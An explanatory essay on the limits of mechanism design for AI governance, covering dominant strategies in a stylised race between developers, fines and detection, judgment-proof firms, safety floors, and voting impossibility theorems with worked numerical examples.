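# Limits on designing AI governance schemes in which safe behavior is a dominant strategy

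## Dominant strategies, private information and what a scheme must achieve

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants who know things the rule-writer does not and will use that knowledge for their own ends. Economists developed it to analyse auctions, taxes and the funding of public works, but the same problem arises in governing artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator or group of governments wants developers (the companies and state programs that build the most capable AI systems) to act safely. But only a developer knows how capable its unreleased systems are, what it would lose by being cautious and how dangerous it thinks its own work is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of this information remains proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it hard for developers to share their risk assessments.

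Rules can do no more for a developer that distrusts its rivals than make safe conduct a dominant strategy, meaning an action at least as good for the developer as any other, whatever its rivals do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several competitors voiced support. But a firm may not slow down if it expects a competitor to carry on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this obstacle in a model where two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading system gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, both are equilibria and the outcome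 depends on what the firms expect of each other, a dependence that would disappear if restraint were a dominant strategy.

### A race with numbers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built an experiment with human players around a deliberately simplified race, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reproduced the game for language models. In every round two developers choose between safe and unsafe development, neither seeing the other's choice first. A developer's payoff for the round is:

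| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Own choice unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Going unsafe gains 1.4 whether the rival is safe (2.4 − 1.0) or unsafe (2.0 − 0.6). It is therefore the dominant strategy in a single round, and a better forecast of the rival's behavior would not change the best choice.

Two unsafe developers earn 2.0 each in a round, while two safe ones earn only 1.0 each. The round is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. The harm from unsafe play comes at the end of the race and falls on the developer that took the risk. The game leaves out bystanders, whom a real regulator presumably cares about most.

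The full race lasts at least five rounds and then stops with probability 0.2 after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. A safe round moves a developer forward by 1 step and an unsafe round by 1.5. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied developers split it. A winner, tied or not, then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of the setback is a ceiling (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of its rounds that it played unsafe. Suppose each developer has to commit to one of two plans, always safe or always unsafe. The expected payoffs are then:

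| Setback ceiling | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

(For example, an always-unsafe developer facing a safe rival collects 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 plus the prize, and at the 60% ceiling it keeps the 121.6 with probability 0.4.)

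With a 10% ceiling, the unsafe plan is still dominant. With the higher ceilings, neither plan is dominant, because the better reply is to match the rival's plan. This result depends partly on allowing only two plans, since a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that never plays one. But the restriction makes it easier to compare the guarantees a scheme might offer.

### What a developer has to believe

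At the 60% ceiling, a developer that stays safe gains 10.4 if its rival also stays safe and loses 21.8 if the rival does not. So it should stay safe only if it thinks the rival is more than about 68% likely to do the same. At the 90% ceiling, a 3% likelihood is enough.

Now suppose each developer knows whether its own ceiling is 10% or 60% but not which ceiling its rival has. This private knowledge is the developer's type. A 10% developer goes unsafe regardless. A 60% developer's choice depends on how likely its rival is to be another 60% developer, and on whether such a rival would stay safe. If both developers put that likelihood at 70%, there is an equilibrium in which 60% developers stay safe and 10% developers go unsafe. If their shared estimate drops to 65%, the equilibrium disappears, even though neither developer's technology or costs have changed.

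In a Bayesian equilibrium, each developer's strategy is the best on average, given shared beliefs about the others' types and correct expectations of how they will play. A developer relying on such an equilibrium has to be right about both how likely the others' types are and how the others will act.

In an ex post equilibrium, each developer's strategy is best whatever the others' types turn out to be, provided the others follow their own strategies, so the probabilities of those types don't matter. The restrained equilibrium above is not ex post, because a 60% developer that discovered it was facing a 10% rival would want to switch to unsafe. A developer in an ex post equilibrium still has to trust its rivals to follow their strategies, whereas a dominant strategy is best whatever they do.

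Organisations that keep secrets from each other are unlikely to share the same beliefs, and a regulator is unlikely to know what each of them believes. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) observes that a planner can base a scheme on average payoffs only if the planner knows the participants' subjective probabilities about one another. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from the economist Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theory is deficient to the extent that it treats as common knowledge "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information".

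### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants do or report into a decision and payments. The decision might be which training runs may go ahead. A payment to or from a participant is a transfer. Most of the positive results assume quasi-linear payoffs, meaning value plus money:

*uᵢ = vᵢ(d, θᵢ) + tᵢ*

Here *d* is the decision, *θᵢ* is developer *i*'s type, *vᵢ* is what the decision is worth to it in money, and *tᵢ* is the transfer it receives, negative if it pays. The assumption lets a designer change incentives with money without changing how much any developer values the decision. That seems a fair approximation for a company weighing a few months' delay, but it is much less obviously right for a state program that believes its country's security is at stake.

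In the formula, *vᵢ* depends only on developer *i*'s own type, a case economists call private values. Values are interdependent if one developer's private information changes what an option is worth to another.

Whether values are private determines how strong an ex post guarantee is in a direct mechanism, where participants report their types. With private values, honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium exactly when it is a dominant strategy. Every possible report is the honest report of some type, so if honesty is a developer's best response whenever its rivals report honestly, it is also the best response when they lie.

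The equivalence fails when values are interdependent. In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) analyze a public good whose value to participant *i* is *i*'s own type, *θᵢ*, plus a weight *γ* times the sum of the other participants' types. With two participants and suitable transfers, *i*'s best report is *θᵢ + γ(θⱼ − θⱼ′)*, where *θⱼ* is participant *j*'s true type and *θⱼ′* is the type *j* reports. If *γ* is zero, *i* should report honestly whatever *j* reports. Otherwise, *i* should report honestly only if *j* does. For example, if *γ* is 0.5 and *j* understates by 0.4, *i* should overstate by 0.2.

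In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris show that in a broad class of settings, a Bayesian guarantee that holds under every belief the participants could have amounts to an ex post guarantee, and so, with private values, to a dominant-strategy one. The class includes quasi-linear payoffs with no restrictions on transfers, but the equivalence can fail where the budget has to balance. Requiring dominance is therefore less excessive than it looks, because a designer who does not know what developers believe about each other needs roughly that guarantee anyway.

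The space of possible mechanisms is enormous: auctions, licences, treaties with several rounds of bargaining. The revelation principle cuts it down. In the dominant-strategy version, which Dasgupta and his co-authors prove, any outcome that some mechanism achieves in dominant strategies is also achievable by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is dominant. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take a mechanism *g* in which each type *θᵢ* has a dominant strategy *sᵢ(θᵢ)*, and define a direct mechanism *h(θ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ))*, which plays those strategies on the participants' behalf.
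2. Reporting *θᵢ′* instead of *θᵢ* in *h* has the same effect as playing *sᵢ(θᵢ′)* instead of *sᵢ(θᵢ)* in *g*, and that cannot help *i*, whatever the others do, because *sᵢ(θᵢ)* was dominant.

Suppose a regulator lets each developer choose between a full audit and a light audit with a fee of 10. A developer picks the full audit if its extra cost over the light one is less than 10. The regulator could instead ask each developer to report that extra cost, then assign the full audit if the reported figure is below 10 and the light audit with the fee otherwise. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, and the outcome is the same.

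The principle matters because it makes impossibility results far-reaching. To prove that no scheme can achieve some goal in dominant strategies, it is enough to prove that no honest-reporting scheme can, even though real institutions are not expected to look like honest-reporting schemes. However, honesty need not be the *only* dominant strategy in the direct version, and Dasgupta and colleagues construct an example in which a dishonest one leads to a bad outcome. Their example depends on participants who are indifferent between outcomes, and they show that the problem goes away when nobody is.

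### Safe acts and honest reports

"Make safety a dominant strategy" can mean two things: making the safe act dominant, or making an honest report dominant.

In the single-round race, a regulator can make the safe act dominant if it can observe each developer's choice and impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the 1.4. It does not need developers to report any information.

Honest reporting guarantees much less about conduct. A regulator that asks every developer what a pause would cost and then throws the answers away has made honesty dominant, since no report changes anything. A mechanism that does use the answers might collect perfectly honest ones from three developers that would all rather race, and correctly conclude that a pause is not worth it to them. And a developer that has reported honestly can still cheat on the resulting decision if nobody is watching. (The revelation principle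 does extend to unobserved actions, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes in its survey for that year's economics prize, but the designer then has to provide incentives for obedience as well as for honesty.)

A regulator does not need reports from developers if it can observe safe conduct and the same conduct is safe for everyone. But when the right amount of caution depends on facts that only developers know, such as whether the losses from a delay outweigh the added safety, the regulator needs truthful reports before it can decide what to require.

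### What a scheme should deliver

Since a scheme can be honest and useless, designers ask for several properties together.

- Strategy-proofness: reporting one's type honestly is a dominant strategy. A regulator that cannot inspect a developer's accounts or unreleased models has few other reasons to believe what it hears. It also does not need a theory of the developers' psychology beyond basic self-interest.
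- Efficiency: the scheme picks the option with the greatest total value to all whose interests are counted. The last few words matter a great deal for AI. If only developers count, an efficient decision can leave the public exposed to a risk that the developers find acceptable.
- Budget balance: transfers among the participants sum to zero. Otherwise somebody outside has to cover the deficit or keep the surplus. Within one country a treasury can do that, though paying AI companies to slow down would be a hard sell. Between rival states there may be no outsider whom both would trust with the money.
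- The participation constraint: each participant does at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Companies may be able to move and states can refuse to sign, and a scheme that loses the leading developer has lost much of its point.

A licensing scheme must attract compliant providers and keep non-compliant ones out. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) model a regulator that charges an entry fee and grants licences whose value depends on test results. They require that compliant providers can expect to more than recover the fee and that non-compliant providers cannot expect to earn it back. A scheme harsh enough to deter every non-compliant provider can easily deter compliant ones too.

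These properties tend to conflict. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and reach an outcome that cannot be improved for one participant without hurting another. An agreement between AI developers is not an exchange economy, so the theorem does not settle whether the same limit applies, but it is a reason to expect trade-offs.

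### Costs, capability and beliefs about risk

A developer's type bundles together different kinds of knowledge, and the obstacles differ for each.

Private costs are the easiest case. The cost of an audit or a delayed launch affects the developer's own payoff and, at least to a first approximation, nobody else's. Developers are tempted to exaggerate these costs, but because values are private, transfers can in principle make honesty a dominant strategy.

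Capability is harder because a developer's progress changes how much a rival gains by speeding up, so any leaked report could affect rivals' choices as well as the regulator's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Tests help the regulator only partly, because a developer will struggle to demonstrate an ability its system lacks but may find it fairly easy to hide one it has.

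Developers' beliefs about risk depend on both evidence and judgement. If one developer has found that a certain kind of system is dangerous, that finding should change how much a rival values its own project, which makes their values interdependent. But two developers can also judge the same evidence differently, and then there is no hidden fact for a mechanism to extract. Their disagreement still matters, because the threat of a penalty after a disaster deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects a disaster.

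One act can reveal more than one kind of information. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that privately knows its evidence of a hazard, its research progress and its cost of reporting. A public warning proves only the hazard, which by itself makes rushing less attractive to a competitor. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory has made progress worth trying to match. An advanced laboratory loses more if the competitor tries to catch up.

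In one example that fits the model, two thirds of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, and a warning is worth 5 to the laboratory that issues it. Pursuit by the competitor reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 6 and a less advanced one's by 2. If the competitor pursues after half of all warnings, a less advanced laboratory reports when its cost is below 5 − 1 = 4, which happens a third of the time. An advanced one reports only when its cost is below 5 − 3 = 2, which happens a sixth of the time. Every warning is true, but advanced laboratories issue only half of them while making two thirds of the dangerous findings.

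## Fines for unsafe conduct that can be observed

Regulating is easiest when the regulator can name the safe act in advance and has some chance of catching developers that do something else. The act might be running a set list of tests before release, or keeping training runs below a stated size. The regulator then needs only a penalty large enough that a developer never benefits from breaking the rule, and it can do without reports from developers.

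### How large the fine has to be

Let *F* be the fine, *p* the probability that a developer that breaks the rule has to pay it, and *q* the probability that a developer that keeps the rule has to pay it anyway, because an inspector made a mistake. Suppose that breaking the rule is worth *g* to the developer before any fine. A violator expects to lose *pF* and an honest developer *qF*, so keeping the rule is better when

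*(p − q)F > g*

The gain *g* varies with what rivals do and with the developer's type. For safety to be dominant, the inequality has to hold for the largest gain that any possible type could make against any rival action. If every violation carries the same fine, it also has to hold for the most profitable way of breaking the rule. Calling that largest gain *G*, the condition is

*F > G / (p − q)*

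The regulator needs an upper bound on the gains from unsafe conduct, but it doesn't need to know which type of developer it is facing. If inspectors accuse honest developers as often as violators, so that *p* equals *q*, no fine will deter violations.

In a single round of the race, where going unsafe gains 1.4, the fine has to exceed 1.4 / 0.45 = 3.11 if *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05. A fine of 4 changes the expected payoffs to:

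| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice safe | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Own choice unsafe | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Safe is now better by 0.4 in both columns. If some developers might privately gain as much as 2.8, the fine has to exceed 6.22, even if most gain far less.

With more than two developers, the gain from going unsafe depends on what the rivals do. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using a formula that divides a fixed benefit among developers in proportion to their speed. With three developers, going unsafe gains 1.38 if both rivals are safe and 1.33 if neither is, so the regulator has to base the fine on 1.38.

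The chance of detection can depend on rivals too, and this matters more. Suppose a regulator has one inspection team, so *p* is 0.5 for a lone violator but only 0.25 for each of two violators. With a fine of 4, a violator expects to lose an extra 1.8 if its rival is safe, which is enough to deter it, but only an extra 0.8 if its rival also violates, which is too little. Mutual safety and mutual violation are then both equilibria, so each developer must again guess what the other will do. Making safety dominant again requires a fine above 7 or a second inspection team.

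The gain also has to include whatever the developer gets later from the violation. In a nine-round race with a 10% setback ceiling, a developer that plays one unsafe round against a rival that plays none wins the whole prize of 100 instead of half of it. Its expected payoff rises from 59 to about 109, so with the same *p* and *q* the fine for that one round would have to exceed about 111. Even with a 90% ceiling, the developer gains about 40 from the single unsafe round. A regulator that based its fine on the immediate saving from skipping a test would leave out this later gain, as would one that looked only at the 1.4.

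### Mistaken fines and voluntary members

Large fines look cheap, since in theory nobody ever breaks the rule. But honest developers still expect to lose *qF* to mistakes. Where joining is voluntary, this limits the fine. If honest membership is worth *B* more than staying outside, before counting mistaken fines, the participation constraint requires *qF* to be no more than *B*. The fine must therefore satisfy

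*G / (p − q) < F ≤ B / q*

With *G* = 2.8, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, the smallest adequate fine costs an honest member 0.31 on average, so membership has to be worth more than that. If *q* rises to 0.2, the fine has to exceed 9.33 and the honest member's expected loss is 1.87. Quadrupling the error rate makes the loss six times as large because a less accurate inspector makes a bigger fine necessary and also imposes it on innocent developers more often. Better detection reduces the expected loss, to 0.16 when *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.05.

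The upper limit can be hard to meet, as the race shows. With a fine of 4, two safe developers each expect to earn 0.8 per round, while two unsafe developers with no scheme each earn 2.0. Neither developer would join for these payoffs alone, so membership would have to bring something else, such as access to a market or a lower risk of disaster.

### When the developer cannot pay

A fine deters only as far as the developer can pay it. Limited liability means that a developer loses at most its assets, or whatever lower cap the law sets. If the most it can lose is *A*, the condition becomes a requirement on detection:

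*p > q + G / A*

If *A* is 4 and private gains may reach 2.8, *p* must be at least 0.75. At exactly 0.75, the developer is indifferent. If *A* is below 2.95, even certain detection is not enough.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that earlier writers had conflated defendants who escape detection with those who cannot pay. The distinction matters here because a regulator can make up for a low *p* by raising *F*, but only until *F* reaches the cap.

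Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 the same as one that creates a liability of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because its expected penalty is much smaller than the expected harm. Once the plant is built, the utility may also spend too little on safety.

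*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example of how limited assets affect precautions. An accident would do harm of 100, and precautions costing 2.49 reduce its probability from 15% to 10%. They are worth taking, since they reduce expected harm by 5. A party with assets of 50 takes them because its own expected payment falls by 2.5. A party with assets of 20 does not, because its expected payment would fall by only 1.

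The 1986 paper finds that this problem is less pronounced under a negligence rule, under which a party that took proper care owes nothing. In the example, the party with assets of 20 would then take the precautions, because spending 2.49 on them avoids an expected payment of 3 (15% of 20). When a party's assets are limited, penalties that depend on conduct give it a stronger incentive to take care than penalties that depend only on harm.

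This matters for AI because a serious accident could plausibly do more harm than any developer could pay for. A sufficiently bad disaster might leave no functioning court, or no developer to sue, and a penalty due only after such a disaster has no deterrent effect, however large it is. Even in a smaller disaster, if the accident would bankrupt the developer anyway, as the setback does in the race, liability adds nothing to what the developer already stands to lose.

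A company can lower the cap on the fines that can be collected from it by paying out its cash to shareholders, borrowing from lenders who get paid first, or moving hazardous work into a subsidiary with few assets. A state program may have a large budget that no foreign court can seize.

### Penalizing conduct before harm occurs

The most direct response is to fine violations when inspectors find them, without waiting for an accident. The fine then has to exceed the gain from violating, which may be much smaller than the harm from an accident.

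Suppose a violation gains a developer 2.8 and adds one percentage point to the probability of a disaster that would do harm of 1,000. The developer has assets of 100, so liability adds only 1 to its expected costs. It goes ahead, even though the expected harm is 10. A conduct fine of 6.3, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, adds 2.835 to the expected cost of violating, and the developer can easily afford to pay it. The fine also works on a developer that thinks disaster is impossible, provided it believes the inspections are effective.

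Shavell (1986) raises two difficulties with regulating safety directly. The regulator has to be able to write a suitable rule, and a developer that follows the rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still undertake projects whose total expected harm exceeds their benefits. Fining a developer before an accident happens also makes the penalty easier to collect, but the violation can be harder to detect, because a skipped test, unlike an accident, may go unnoticed.

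### Deposits, insurance and licences

A deposit solves the collection problem because the developer pays the amount of the fine in advance into an account it doesn't control, and gets it back if it keeps the rule. But the money sits idle in the meantime. If that costs 10%, a deposit of 6.3 costs an honest developer 0.63, plus an expected 0.32 in mistaken forfeits, so membership has to be worth about 0.95 to the developer instead of 0.32. The deposit can also be impossibly large, as in the nine-round race, where it would have to exceed the prize the developers are competing for.

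Requiring developers to hold minimum assets is a looser version of the same idea. It keeps out the parties with the least to lose, but some of them may be worth letting in. In Shavell's 1986 example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators that were willing to pay the $100,000 and might have taken reasonable care. For this reason, the best asset requirement in Shavell's 2005 model is always lower than the possible harm.

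That model assumes that precautions affect how likely an accident is. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) instead assumes that they affect how much harm the accident does, and finds that banning judgment-proof parties outright can be optimal. Some AI precautions, such as preparing to shut down a system that has gone wrong, also affect the amount of harm, so the case for strict entry requirements may be stronger in those cases.

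Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. Suppose someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe precautions and price them, insurance also strengthens the incentive to be careful. Cutting the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability for someone uninsured.

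If the insurer cannot observe precautions, insurance further weakens the incentive to take care. The premium is the same however careful the insured party is, and paying it leaves them with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake. In the 1986 model, making full cover compulsory here leads injurers to take no care. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either, because a judgment-proof party has little reason to pay for cover against losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. The person with $30,000 who insured against the full $100,000 would spend seven tenths of the premium covering the $70,000 they could not have paid themselves.

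Insurance deters unsafe conduct only when insurers can observe it. If the regulator can observe it too, the regulator can impose a fine directly, and insurance is mainly useful for compensating victims. For deterrence, insurance is most useful where insurers can judge precautions that the regulator cannot. It's unclear whether they can do this for frontier AI, where they have little accident history to price from. For the largest harms, the insurer's own assets also limit how much it can pay.

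Withdrawing a developer's licence takes away its future profits, which can be worth much more than its current assets. Suppose the developer can pay at most 4 and its licence is worth another 3. Losing both costs it 7, so the detection rate needed to deter a gain of 2.8 falls from 0.75 to 0.45. But the penalty shrinks when it is most needed, because a developer that is about to go out of business, or that expects one last violation to win the race, puts little value on keeping its licence. A government that depends on a developer's systems may also hesitate to shut it down, and the developer will take that into account when it estimates *p*.

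Shavell also considers making related parties liable, such as a parent company. This helps if those parties have assets and can control the injurer, and it gives companies less reason to hide risky work in a subsidiary. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, though imprisonment is costly for society.

### Floors that cover only part of the supply chain

Even a perfectly enforced rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong party. General-purpose AI systems often pass through several companies before they reach a user. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist company that builds the AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or safety floor, for either or both.

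In the simplest version, the companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The generalist then brings safety up to a level *β₀*, at a cost of *β₀²*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *β₁*, at a cost of *(β₁ − β₀)²*. Revenue equals *β₁*, so it rises with safety. With equal shares and no regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, at a cost of 0.0625. Final safety and revenue are both 0.5, so each company receives 0.25 and earns 0.1875 after its cost.

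Now suppose the regulator imposes a floor of 0.49 on the specialist alone. This looks harmless, since safety is already higher. But the generalist can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work:

1. The specialist reaches 0.49 on its own at a cost of 0.2401. Its revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit of 0.0049 and stays in the market.
2. The generalist collects 0.245 and spends nothing, which beats the 0.1875 it earned before.
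3. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

Without the floor, this would not have worked, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist's share would have fallen to 0.125. With the floor, the generalist can be sure that somebody else will fill the gap.

The loss in this example is small, but lower floors can reduce safety more. With equal shares, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by about a quarter at the bottom of that range. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some floor below the unregulated safety level will backfire.

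Setting floors for both companies can produce a much better outcome. With a floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have wanted this outcome even without regulation, but neither could rely on the other to invest enough. Once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25.

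The backfiring effect does not appear in a more recent model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. In this model, minimum safety levels never reduce total safety investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms. According to Tsoy, the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use stylized quadratic costs and do not directly model downstream competition and bargaining.

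In Tsoy's model, the firms aim for a total level of safety and make up whatever the provider leaves undone. Suppose the total is 100 and the provider supplies 40. The firms add 60, and would add 100 if the provider supplied nothing. A floor of 90 therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to shirk. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the specialist adds a fixed amount unless a floor forces it to do more.

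A floor of 120 binds, but the provider still has no reason to cut back. Any safety work it does saves the firms money, and it can recover part of that saving because it negotiates its fee after investing. In the older model, by contrast, the generalist fixes its share of revenue before it decides how much to invest.

Strict floors reduce profits, so firms may decline to use the model and the provider may leave the market. Tsoy's analysis also assumes perfect enforcement with sufficiently large fines, and it covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks. In an extension, Tsoy finds that splitting existing liability between the provider and the firms does not change investment, because the provider passes on its share through higher fees. This presumably does not hold if some firms are judgment-proof.

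The choice between the models depends on whether downstream firms would finish the safety work without a rule. They might if a chatbot could give their customers bad legal advice, since the customers would complain to them. They have less reason to when the harm falls on strangers, and they may be unable to if the hazard comes from capabilities the original developer built in. A regulator that is unsure can apply the rule to the upstream developer too. In Tsoy's model, an upstream floor never lowers total investment, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, suitable floors on both companies make the product safer and both companies better off.

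## Choosing a common safety rule without payments

A regulator can use fines to enforce a rule it has already written, but it may need developers' reports to decide what the rule should be. Payments could help keep those reports honest, but a regulator may have no budget for them, and rival states may refuse to pay each other. A regulator that uses the reports to choose a rule without payments is in effect holding a vote.

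Suppose three developers vote on which of three rules should govern them: licensing (L), liability for accidents (T) or a pause (P). The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to P. Their true rankings are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer 1 | L | T | P |
| Developer 2 | T | L | P |
| Developer 3 | P | T | L |

If each developer votes for its favorite, each option gets one vote and the tie goes to P. Developer 1 can do better by voting for T, which then wins by two votes to one. Developer 2 could instead make L win by voting for it. But if both of them switch, there is another three-way tie and P wins again. Developer 1's best vote depends on how it expects developer 2 to vote, so it has no dominant strategy.

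### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A different voting rule might handle these rankings better, but it would still be subject to a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. The theorem, as stated in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977), covers any rule that asks each participant to rank the options, allows every possible ranking, and picks a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, such a rule is either open to manipulation or dictatorial, meaning that one participant always gets its favorite among the options that can win.

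The proof is fairly short for two developers and three options. Developer 2's menu is the set of options it can still obtain once developer 1 has submitted its ballot. Suppose that the rule is strategy-proof and that each of L, T and P can win.

1. Developer 2 always gets its favorite option on the menu. Otherwise it would gain by submitting whichever ballot produces that option.
2. Developer 1's first choice is always on the menu. Say it is L. Some pair of ballots makes L win. If developer 2 submits its ballot from that pair, developer 1 can get L, so its honest ballot must get L too.
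3. The menu depends only on developer 1's first choice. Suppose two ballots that put L first left different menus, with P on only one of them. If developer 2 ranks P first and L second, one ballot leads to P and the other to L. A developer 1 whose honest ballot led to P would gain by submitting the other one.
4. The menu contains either developer 1's first choice alone or every option. Suppose putting L first left a menu of L and T. Let developer 1's true ranking be L-P-T and developer 2's be P-T-L. Developer 2 then gets T. If developer 1 had put P first, P would have been on the menu and developer 2 would have taken it. Developer 1 prefers P to T, so it would gain by lying.
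5. The menu is of the same kind whatever developer 1 puts first. Suppose putting L first left only L, while putting T first left everything. If developer 1's true ranking is T-L-P and developer 2 wants P, honesty leads to P. Developer 1 would gain by putting L first.

So either developer 1 always gets its first choice or developer 2 does. The last two steps need a third option, so the theorem doesn't apply when there are only two. The same argument works with more options, and induction extends it to more developers.

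Instead of voting by ranking, developers could award scores, exchange offers or bargain over several rounds. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers all such procedures that don't involve chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and no participant can force whichever one it likes, then at least one participant has no dominant strategy for some preferences it could hold. The revelation principle explains why more elaborate procedures don't avoid this problem.

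The theorem doesn't show that manipulation would be common. To gain from a false vote, a developer has to predict its rivals' votes fairly well, though a few companies that watch each other closely might be able to. The theorem also assumes that participants could rank the outcomes in any order. Schemes with payments don't meet this assumption because, under a given rule, everyone prefers more money to less. *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) characterizes the schemes with payments in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

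### Two options, or a lottery

A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, since voting against one's favorite can only help the other option. But the regulator must still decide which two to offer, and that choice affects the result. With the rankings above, T beats both of the others by two votes to one, and L beats P by the same margin, so P loses to both even though it won the three-way vote. A regulator that offers L and P will therefore get licensing, and one that offers T with either of the others will get liability. If the regulator lets developers choose the pair, the whole procedure has three possible outcomes and Gibbard's theorem applies again.

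The regulator can also make honesty a dominant strategy by using chance. Under random dictatorship, the regulator draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A developer's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so the developer should name its true favorite. Developers also have no reason to lie if the regulator draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the example, random dictatorship gives each option a one-third chance of being chosen, while the random pair gives T a two-thirds chance and L a one-third chance.

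Gibbard calls these schemes unattractive but proves that every strategy-proof scheme combining rankings with chance is a lottery over schemes in which either only one participant has any influence or only two options can win. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extends the result to procedures that don't use rankings. If the scheme must also never select an option that everyone ranks below some other one, only lotteries over dictators are left. The random pair fails this requirement because, if everyone ranks T above P and P above L, it still selects P whenever the draw leaves out T.

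Random dictatorship can be wasteful too. Suppose each developer values its first choice at 1, its second at 0.9 and its last at 0. The lottery is then worth 0.63 to each developer, whereas getting T for certain is worth at least 0.9 to each. Gibbard shows that a strategy-proof scheme that always avoids this kind of waste must be an ordinary dictatorship. A regulator would also struggle to defend a one-in-three chance of letting the least careful developer choose the safety rule.

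### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The regulator has more options if it can rule out some preferences in advance. Suppose the only question is how long a hold on large training runs should last. Preferences are single-peaked if each developer has an ideal length and likes a hold less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of tax rates and thermostat settings. The rankings of L, T and P are also single-peaked if L is the lightest rule and P the heaviest.

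Suppose three developers' ideal lengths are 0, 3 and 12 months. Their average is 5, but if the rule adopts the average, developers can gain by exaggerating. The developer that wants 3 months can report 0 and lower the average to 4. The one that wants 12 can report 33 and raise the average to 12.

The median is 3, and no developer can improve on it by lying:

- The developer that wants 3 months already has its ideal.
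- The developer that wants no hold changes nothing by reporting any length up to 3, and lengthens the hold if it reports more.
- The developer that wants 12 months changes nothing by reporting any length from 3 upwards, and shortens the hold if it reports less.

Colluding doesn't help either, because any rule that is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences also resists manipulation by groups, as Elkind and colleagues explain. The median rule even works on the earlier vote, where it picks T, the median of the three first choices.

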